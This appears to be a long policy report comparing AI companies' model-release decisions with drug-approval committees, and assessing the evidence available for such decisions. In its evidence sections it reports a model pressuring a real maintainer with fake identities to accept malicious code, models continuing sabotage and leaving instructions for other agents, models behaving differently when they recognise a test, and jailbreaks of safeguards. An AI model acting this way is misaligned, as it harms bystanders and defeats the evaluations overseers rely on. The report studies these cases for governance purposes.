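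Meanwhile, new vaccines go without a recommendation. The FDA approved Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over in August 2026, but private insurers do not have to pay for it until a lawful committee votes. Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* (2026) reports that some patients have paid for the vaccine themselves, and that physician groups have written their own guidance in the committee's place.

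## Who decides today whether an AI model is released, and how?

In the United States, an AI company decides for itself whether to release a model, following a procedure it wrote. No federal law requires it to consult a committee first. Federal law does have rules about who sits on a committee like the new vaccine committee, which is why medical groups could challenge that committee in court.

A company's procedure for deciding whether to release a model is usually part of its safety framework, a published policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, describe in some detail how they go from test results to a release decision.

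### OpenAI's advisory group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it creates a new kind of threat.

Before a release, staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. They decide in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached one of the two levels. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude that the model has reached a level, conclude that it has not, or ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study. The group bases its conclusion on the scores and other evidence, including how reliable the tests are.

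If the model has reached a level, staff write a Safeguards Report. It describes the ways the model could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, asks for more testing, or proposes stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can make it without the group. That person also appoints the group's members, who serve for a year at a time, and its chair, who decides the group's position when a final decision is needed. The board of directors can reverse the decision on release. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. OpenAI made the committee independent in 2024 and named Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as its chair.

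For major releases, OpenAI publishes what it tested, the results and its reasons for going ahead, though it sometimes removes parts. Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, but OpenAI doesn't promise to publish the recommendation, so the public might never find out if the chief executive overruled the group.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident. OpenAI will not release a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, although it gives no number for that level. The company also records why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail, which is useful because someone can later check whether any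 of those conditions has occurred.

In August 2026, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* and had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, seemed to be approaching the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had said in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level.

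It is also unclear how stable the team behind the reports is. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Anthropic's two executives

At Anthropic, the main document is a Risk Report, published every three to six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, sets out how staff prepare the report. Internal experts assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues look for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy.

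These two people decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with any development or release that depends on it. The policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors.

A Risk Report, unlike the file on a new drug, covers all the models Anthropic has on the market at a given date, some of which may have been there for months. If the company releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis. The officer approves individual releases on the basis of the company's risk assessments.

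If Anthropic started using a powerful model internally between two reports, it also has to explain in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still seems reasonable given new information. NICE has no such routine for the drugs it rejects. But Anthropic is reviewing its own decisions, and a company may be slow to recognise its own mistakes.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its case from numbered claims. One is that the models covered are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice. A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Another claim is that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Nobody can score these phrases against later events unless the company states the probabilities they stand for. The report also includes a review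 of the assessment written by Claude, the model being assessed.

At least 200 Anthropic employees see the full report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The review excludes "substantive outcomes", so Anthropic would pass if it followed every step but misjudged a model.

Google DeepMind's arrangement is broadly similar. Under the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reaches a listed level of dangerous capability goes on general release only after an internal governance body has accepted its safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

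### What an FDA panel has that these groups lack

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes a vote at any stage below the board.

| | FDA advisory committee | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the evidence | The company and, separately, FDA staff | OpenAI staff | Anthropic staff |
| Who reviews the assessment | Outside experts chosen by the FDA | A group chosen by the chief executive or a designee | Colleagues and usually some outsiders |
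| Who decides | The FDA | The chief executive or a designee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| How reviewers give their view | Each votes by name | The chair settles the group's view | Written comments |
| What the public learns of it | The transcript and every vote | The company's reasons | The company's reasons |

Because OpenAI's advisers don't vote, an outsider can't tell whether they all supported a release or whether the chair went against most of them. But a vote would add little if the advisers depended on the person they were advising. Members of an FDA panel, by contrast, do not work for the company whose drug they judge.

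The first row of the table probably matters more. An FDA panel or a NICE committee can see where the company's analysts and a second team disagree, and ask why. AI companies' own staff run the tests, interpret them and write the report, and the companies' procedures don't require a second team to produce a competing estimate. If the staff share a mistaken assumption, even a careful reader of the report may miss it.

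### From Claude Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The company gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, as it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

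Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make decisions like these, so they presumably made both. The restriction seems to have been a judgement call that was more cautious than the written rules required. The policy's current list of thresholds covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems and the automation of research, but has no separate entry for hacking.

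Anthropic (2026) lists a policy revision on 29 April that gave the Trust more power over external reviews, and another on 26 May that changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Two decisions on closely related models, made about two months apart, therefore fell under different versions of the policy.

The formula for approving a drug, with its gain B from a good product and loss L from a bad one, helps explain how the answer could change so quickly. Giving the model only to defenders keeps part of B and removes much of L, because few attackers can reach it. Safeguards that divert dangerous requests also reduce L while leaving ordinary users most of the benefit. Anthropic's release of the model in June could therefore be consistent with its decision in April, even if its view of the model's abilities had not changed.

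It is harder to say whether the April judgement was accurate. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. This finding gives the restriction some outside support. The review also shows the advantage of a limited release over no release, since people outside the company could use the model and report what it did.

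### When a rival goes first

Anthropic used to promise more than it does now. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. A rewrite in February 2026 separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

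Anthropic explains this as a collective action problem. If a careful company stops while others continue, careless companies set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

The argument changes how a company measures risk. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack is 1% if nobody releases a model of a certain strength, 3% if one company does, and 3.5% if two do. A company that expects its rival to release can truthfully say that its own release adds only half a percentage point, and the rival can say the same. If both release their models, the risk rises by 2.5 points, although each company attributed only 0.5 to its own model.

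Both frameworks contain safeguards against this reasoning. If it plays a major part in a decision at Anthropic, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. The policy doesn't require their approval of a Risk Report in any other case. The company must also state plainly when it thinks the absolute risk is high. If it has clear evidence of a significant lead with a model that can automate AI research, it must delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has that lead.

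A clause in OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards only after it has rigorously confirmed that another developer has a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that the overall risk will not meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than the rival. The rival must already have such a system, so two companies could not both invoke the clause just because each expects the other to act. When OpenAI introduced the clause in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that experts were divided on the new framework as a whole. Under the previous version, the company had said it would not release any model above "medium" risk.

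### Marking the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It publishes all 780 scores, each with the relevant quotation, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

Anthropic had the highest total, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%.

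The gap was widest on governance, which covers who decides and who checks. The median score was 20%, while the best practices combined would have scored 75%. Only four companies scored above zero for having an executive in charge of risk: Anthropic with 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft with 25% each. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

Rules for going ahead or stopping were vague. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say or a veto. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. A reader therefore can't use most frameworks to predict how a company would respond to a given test result, or to show afterwards that it broke a commitment.

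Low marks on governance are harder to excuse than low marks elsewhere, because banks already have independent risk officers and audit departments that AI companies can copy. Methods for estimating the risk of a new AI model are still developing, and even a company that combined the best practices would have scored only 39% on risk analysis.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring documents has limits. A company may do more or less than it has written down. The criteria record whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and another marker might have given different scores. The benchmark comes from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, so a critic who rejects that model of good risk management will give the totals less weight. Anthropic's score predates its 2026 rewrite, which dropped the unilateral promise to pause and added the Risk Reports.

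A high score would not show that a company judges its models accurately, either. The indicators Oortwijn and colleagues suggested for health committees had the same limitation. Stelling and colleagues see the current frameworks mainly as tools for companies to improve their own risk management, and as weak tools for holding companies to account.

### Outsiders inside the companies

Since the autumn of 2026, a few outsiders have been able to see more than the published documents. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now had access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

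OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. A delay could matter a great deal for a release decision, because a warning published after the launch cannot prevent it.

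Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits their access better than their power, because a bank examiner reports to an authority that can order the bank to change what it does, while METR can only report its findings. None of the embedded assessors at either company decides whether a model is released.

Anthropic's policy also provides for formal external review of its Risk Reports. The reviewers receive a nearly complete version of the report and publish their opinion of the reasoning, the level of risk and the redactions. They must have no financial interest in the company, and the Trust must approve them. A review is required only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model able to automate AI research and omits so much that outside researchers could not judge its conclusions.

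The timing limits what such a review can change. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. Ordinarily, the two executives have approved the report by then. Anthropic says it will try to schedule this review before the board's and may later require that order.

Even so, outside reports could improve decisions indirectly. Executives who know that six informed outsiders will publish their own account have a reason to take inconvenient evidence seriously. The assessors may also notice errors that the companies' staff share, as the academic group at NICE is supposed to do. If the companies published their own estimates alongside the assessors', researchers could eventually find out whose were more accurate.

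### Why the companies keep the decision

The companies do not claim to be the ideal judges. Anthropic's policy states that its recommendations for the industry would work best if third parties determined whether each developer's safety argument was adequate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI's leaders later proposed requiring developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of shared capability thresholds.

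AI companies justify making release decisions themselves for now partly by arguing that nobody else is ready to. Anthropic says that there are no well-established organisations or procedures for reviewing a Risk Report. More broadly, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most risk standards for AI were written for narrow systems, and that the science of newer systems changes too fast for a stable consensus. An outside committee would therefore have few agreed criteria to apply.

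Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives another reason for companies like Anthropic, which he runs, to stay at the front. He argues that a leading company that behaves responsibly attracts staff and customers, and its competitors then copy its practices. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first, but he wants laws to slow development.

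Critics doubt that a company competing to develop AI can judge its own models fairly. In November 2026, the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, as Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported. A public statement that Tegmark signed the same month called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the company's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The signers included safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster.

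The conflict of interest matters even if everyone at a company is honest, because the approval threshold, L / (L + B), can be lower for the company than for society. Suppose a safe release is worth 10 units to the company and another 20 to everyone else, while in a catastrophe the company would lose 50 units and the world as a whole 1,000. The company's threshold is then 50 / 60, or 83%, and society's is 1,000 / 1,030, or 97%. An executive who sincerely believes the model is 90% likely to be safe would release it if they considered only the company's gains and losses, but would hold it back if they considered society's.

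A public-spirited executive could use the second threshold, and Anthropic's reports must explain whether the benefits to the world justify the risks. But outsiders cannot verify which threshold someone applied.

The argument about rivals concerns how strict the standard should be, not who should decide. An outside panel could apply the same standard, including an allowance for what competitors are doing. Secrecy has become a weaker objection to such a panel now that METR's staff work inside both companies. Speed is a better objection, because a company may want to release several models in a year, and an outside body that needed months for each would delay fixes along with new dangers.

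### What governments can require

American governments mostly hold AI companies to rules the companies write themselves. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Such a law may also discourage companies from writing precise rules, because vague ones are harder to break.

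On 29 September 2026, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will be in place before they have an agreed standard to audit against. Like METR, the auditors will examine the companies, and under the accord the companies still decide whether to release a model.

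Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would go further, though none is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This comes closest to drug regulation, and as with drugs, wrong refusals would be harder to see than wrong approvals. Companies have a reason to set the threshold for approval too low, but an official who is blamed for wrong approvals and gets no credit for avoiding wrong refusals has a reason to set it too high.

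Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Liability would directly address the conflict of interest. If the company in the earlier example had to pay the whole 1,000 units, its threshold would rise from 83% to 99%. That is stricter than society's threshold because the company still receives only a third of the benefit. In practice, the effect would be smaller because no company could pay for a real catastrophe.

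The European Union relies on intervening after a model is on the market. Its AI Act sets up a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI developers. Under Article 90, the panel can send the EU's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. The European Commission may then demand information, evaluate the model and, if necessary, ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The panel can therefore prompt an investigation, but the Commission does not have to act on its alert, and a company does not need the panel's agreement to release a model.

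## How good is the evidence an AI release committee would judge?

Whoever decides whether to release a new AI model, whether a company's executives or an outside panel, has to predict what it will do once millions of people can use it. An FDA panel can read how patients who took a drug fared, but the file on a new AI model contains mostly tests of the model and experts' estimates of what people might do with it.

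### What a model can do, and what people can do with it

Capability tests are the most developed kind of evidence. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 advanced systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI uses hacking tests to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported that AISI had cut the estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded that trend.

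Both models succeeded on nearly all of the longest tasks, so the tests could no longer measure the models' limits. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. A committee could conclude that the models can do at least that much, but it could not tell how much more they can do.

AISI also has models attack simulated networks. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AISI cautioned that these results do not show how the models would do against a company that defends its network.

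A capability test also leaves out the person who would misuse the model. To measure how much the model would help such a person, researchers can give it to some volunteers and only ordinary tools to others, assign both groups a harmless substitute for a dangerous task, and compare how many succeed. This is the closest AI evidence comes to a drug trial, but Ziosi and colleagues report that evaluations with representative numbers of people are uncommon.

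Small trials leave a lot of doubt. Suppose 6 of 30 volunteers complete a task without the model and 12 of 30 complete it with the model. The success rate doubles, from 20% to 40%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +43 percentage points. The model might make no difference, or it might triple the success rate.

### Safeguards and behaviour

Companies add safeguards so that a model refuses dangerous requests. AISI's testers try to get round them by finding a "universal jailbreak", a general method that works on many requests. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But they found some way round the safeguards of every system they tested. Hours of effort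 are also hard to convert into a probability of misuse, because one person who finds a jailbreak can publish it for others to use within minutes.

Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. In one set, AISI checked whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Mythos Preview actively did so in 7% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did.

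Even a score of zero has a margin of error. If a model never misbehaves in 300 independent tries, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 cases in a million uses. AISI advised caution because its scenarios cover only some kinds of misbehaviour and because models increasingly recognise that they are in a test.

### When the model recognises the test

Anthropic measured this recognition in Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scored each transcript of a behavioural audit from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three other recent Claude models, according to the system card, the document Anthropic publishes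 with a new model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objected that the card gives little idea of whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

AISI reported a higher figure from a different measure in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

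To see what this does to a test result, suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of all test runs and suspects a test in a share r of them. In the worst case, it behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, so all the misbehaviour comes from the remaining runs. Its rate in those runs is then

1% / (1 − r).

The rate is 2% if r is 50%, and 25% if r is 96%. A committee that expected 1% in ordinary use could therefore be wrong by a factor of 25. The true figure is probably much lower, because a model that thinks it might be in a test may not act on that thought, and may have the same thought during real work. But we can't tell how much lower from the test result alone.

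Recognition also makes bad behaviour harder to interpret, as an accident at AISI in July 2026 showed. The institute had asked several models to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access turned on and safeguards against hacking turned off. *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* (Thubron) reports that models took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in ten of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, the model invented several identities to press the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm.

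The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. If it had sincerely believed this, the incident would be weaker evidence about how it treats people it knows to be real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI investigators Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation and found that the model's justifications were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The investigators advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasons that nothing is real.

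That advice is sensible, but it doesn't help a committee interpret good behaviour. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether this is because they were trained better or because they recognised they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Evaluators can try to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test that none of the models tested could reliably tell from real use, although that was in April and models have changed since. Evaluators can also examine or alter a model's internal states, but Apollo Research (2026) argues that this requires deeper access than outsiders usually get. Capability tests need these safeguards too, because a model that recognises one may deliberately underperform, as O'Brien explains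 in *Evaluation Awareness*.

### Incidents after release

Once a model is in use, evidence of its real effects could in principle correct the forecasts. Ziosi and colleagues describe several public databases of AI incidents, but reporting is voluntary and the databases are incompatible. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, add that records of software flaws usually omit whether AI played a part in an attack. They expect it to become even harder to compare what criminals can do with and without AI, because once most criminals use it, nobody will have data on what they could do without it. Trials with volunteers may then be the only way to find out.

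An incident database also lacks a denominator. AISI could report ten bad runs out of 122, but someone who counts ten bad incidents among the public doesn't know whether they came from a thousand uses or a billion. Even AISI's rate should be interpreted cautiously, because its runs were not independent. Mythos 5 left instructions online for other agents taking the test, and later agents found and followed them.

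### How to build a risk estimate

Since none of this evidence measures the risk itself, some researchers combine it in a quantitative model. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine, each for one kind of cyberattack. They start with a scenario, such as a criminal group that holds a small company's data to ransom, and estimate four quantities:

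expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success.

The researchers divide the attack into steps, estimate the chance that each succeeds given that the previous one did, and multiply these to get the chance that the whole attack succeeds. They first fill in the risk model for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then ask experts how each number would change if attackers had an AI model that could complete certain test tasks. According to the companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the aim is to determine any AI model's level of risk from its capabilities.

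Here is an invented example with three steps.

| | Without the AI model | With it: best guess | With it: high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 80 | 100 | 125 |
| Attempts per group per year | 16 | 20 | 25 |
| Step 1: get into the network | 32% | 40% | 50% |
| Step 2: spread unnoticed | 5% | 15% | 45% |
| Step 3: disable the backups | 5% | 15% | 45% |
| Harm per successful attack | $1.6m | $2m | $2.5m |

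Without the AI model, there are 1,280 attempts a year. Each has a 0.32 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.08%, chance of success, so about one attack succeeds and the expected harm is $1.6 million. With the model, the best guesses are 2,000 attempts a year and a 0.9% chance of success for each, so 18 succeed and the expected harm is $36 million.

Suppose experts are 90% sure that each number with the AI model lies between its value in the first column, where the model gives no help, and its value in the last. Multiplying all the high estimates gives $791 million, but if the errors are independent, the numbers will rarely all be that high at once. A simulation like those health economists run on their models would give a 90% range of about $7 million to $181 million for the yearly harm.

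Steps 2 and 3 account for 92% of that uncertainty (measured as variance on a logarithmic scale). Knowing exactly how much the AI model helps with those two steps would narrow the range to $23–56 million, while knowing the other four numbers exactly would leave it at $8–170 million. A committee with this analysis would know to ask for better tests of spreading and of disabling backups, and not to spend time on the number of criminal groups.

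The range also depends on the assumption that errors in the estimates for different steps are independent. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. If the errors in steps 2 and 3 rise and fall together, the range widens to $4–339 million, even though the individual estimates stay the same.

In the real study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts worked on one of the nine scenarios, and each had to give about 50 estimates over two rounds, with a discussion in between. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that value.

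For the other scenarios, the researchers had a language model play five different experts. On the shared scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. The two estimates of how much AI raised the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

The AI of late 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimate fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the starting data, which removed some very bad outcomes from the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They published them so that experts could pinpoint where they disagree.

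That is an advantage over a single overall figure. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50% (Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Someone who thinks the chance is 5% can't tell from his number alone which part of his reasoning to dispute.

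### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A committee also needs to know how much risk is too much. A risk threshold sets this limit as a probability and a severity. In US aviation, for instance, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold instead requires extra safeguards once a model can do a specified task, such as finding unknown flaws in well-protected systems.

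Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider risk thresholds better in principle than capability thresholds. Risk thresholds concern the harm that society cares about, and they put hacking and biological weapons on the same scale. A company that sets one in advance also can't decide after seeing the estimate that the risk is acceptable. But risk is much harder to measure than capabilities, and the estimates are so unreliable that the company could still easily produce a low one.

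Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They think risk thresholds should play a more direct part if risk estimates improve, and they regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds.

The invented cyberattack model shows why a risk threshold can't yet decide a case by itself. Suppose the limit is $50 million of expected harm a year. The best guess of $36 million is below the limit, but the average of the simulated results is above it, at about $58 million, because a few very bad outcomes pull the average up. A company that wanted to release its AI model could truthfully report $36 million as the best guess.

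But capability thresholds are most useful while models are still below them, and this weakness has become more important since 2024. OpenAI's Astra has reached the company's highest level for cyberattacks, so the remaining question is whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough. Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can answer that without some estimate of the risk.

Lawmakers have moved part of the way towards risk thresholds. California's law defines a catastrophic risk by the deaths or damage it could cause, but a full risk threshold would also state how likely such an event is allowed to be. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI tells companies to estimate risks, in words or numbers, and to leave a safety margin for errors in testing, safeguards that fail and later improvements to the model. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies still rely on capability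 thresholds, often without a safety margin.

Researchers have also proposed models to estimate the chance of crossing a risk threshold. Jackson and colleagues, some of whom developed such a model, doubt that current ones are ready for this use. A model covers only the scenarios someone thought of, so its estimate of total risk may be a lower bound. That is good enough for comparing two safeguards but not for declaring a product safe. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models on different assumptions, as climate scientists do, and looking for conclusions the models share.

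### Beside a drug dossier

The evidence on an AI model has some advantages over the evidence on a drug. Testers can run identical copies of a model thousands of times, and AISI could recreate the July incident to find out what caused it, neither of which is possible with a patient.

A NICE committee can express longer life, fewer side effects and less pain in a single unit, the QALY, but AI has no comparable measure. A release might make scientists more productive, ransomware more common and elections easier to manipulate. Most of the available evidence concerns harm, so a committee would also know little about the benefit it would give up by refusing a release. Koessler and colleagues note that company revenue, which some regulators use as a stand-in for benefit, would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery.

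Nobody can run a randomised trial of rare catastrophes, and past experience provides almost no evidence about them. Suppose a committee set a limit of one in ten million per year on the chance that a model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. To be 95% confident from experience alone that a model meets this limit, someone would have to observe about 30 million years of use without such an event. Nuclear engineers face similar numbers, but they can list the ways a reactor might fail and test the parts. Jackson and colleagues argue that this doesn't work for general-purpose AI because nobody can list its possible failures in advance.

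A pill also stays the same after approval, but users and companies keep connecting AI models to new tools and finding better ways to prompt them. A model may therefore be able to do things in December that it couldn't do when the committee judged it in June.

The harm from an AI model can also fall on people who never chose to use it. A patient who takes a risky cancer drug bears most of the risk and the benefit, and can refuse it. But the maintainer in the AISI incident had no part in the test. Patients' willingness to accept risk was a reason to approve RP1, the melanoma treatment, but users' enthusiasm for an AI model is a much weaker reason to release it.

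### Safety cases

A safety case can bring all this evidence together, and Google DeepMind requires one before some releases. The method spread in industries such as energy and transport after accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s led people to doubt that following design rules was enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four parts: a safety objective, an argument that the system meets it, the evidence for each claim, and the conditions under which the argument holds. Reviewers treat the system as unsafe unless the argument convinces them.

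Their sketch for an AI model uses the limit of one in ten million as its objective. Its argument is that the model can't cause a catastrophe because it lacks the necessary abilities, supported by capability tests and outside attempts to break the model. The sketch allows for a year of improvements in prompting and tools, after which the developer must write a new case.

At least for hacking, that argument no longer works for the strongest models. Their developers have to argue instead that safeguards will stop attackers and that the models won't misuse their own abilities. Their case therefore depends on safeguard tests, which every system has failed to some extent, and on behavioural tests, which models increasingly recognise as tests.

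Critics in other industries say safety cases give false assurance because a good one is very hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. Ziosi and colleagues treat it as an open question whether safety cases suit AI at all. The method comes from mature technologies and is least useful where risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model.

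Buhl and colleagues see its flexibility as an advantage in a fast-moving field because developers can change their methods without waiting for new rules. An expiry date also helps, but only if the forecast behind it is sound. AISI's estimates of how fast hacking ability grows show how quickly such a forecast can fail, although they concern new models rather than improvements to old ones. A year of growth at the rate AISI estimated in November 2025 would take only about seven months at the rate it estimated the following February.

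## How would a structured committee for AI releases work?

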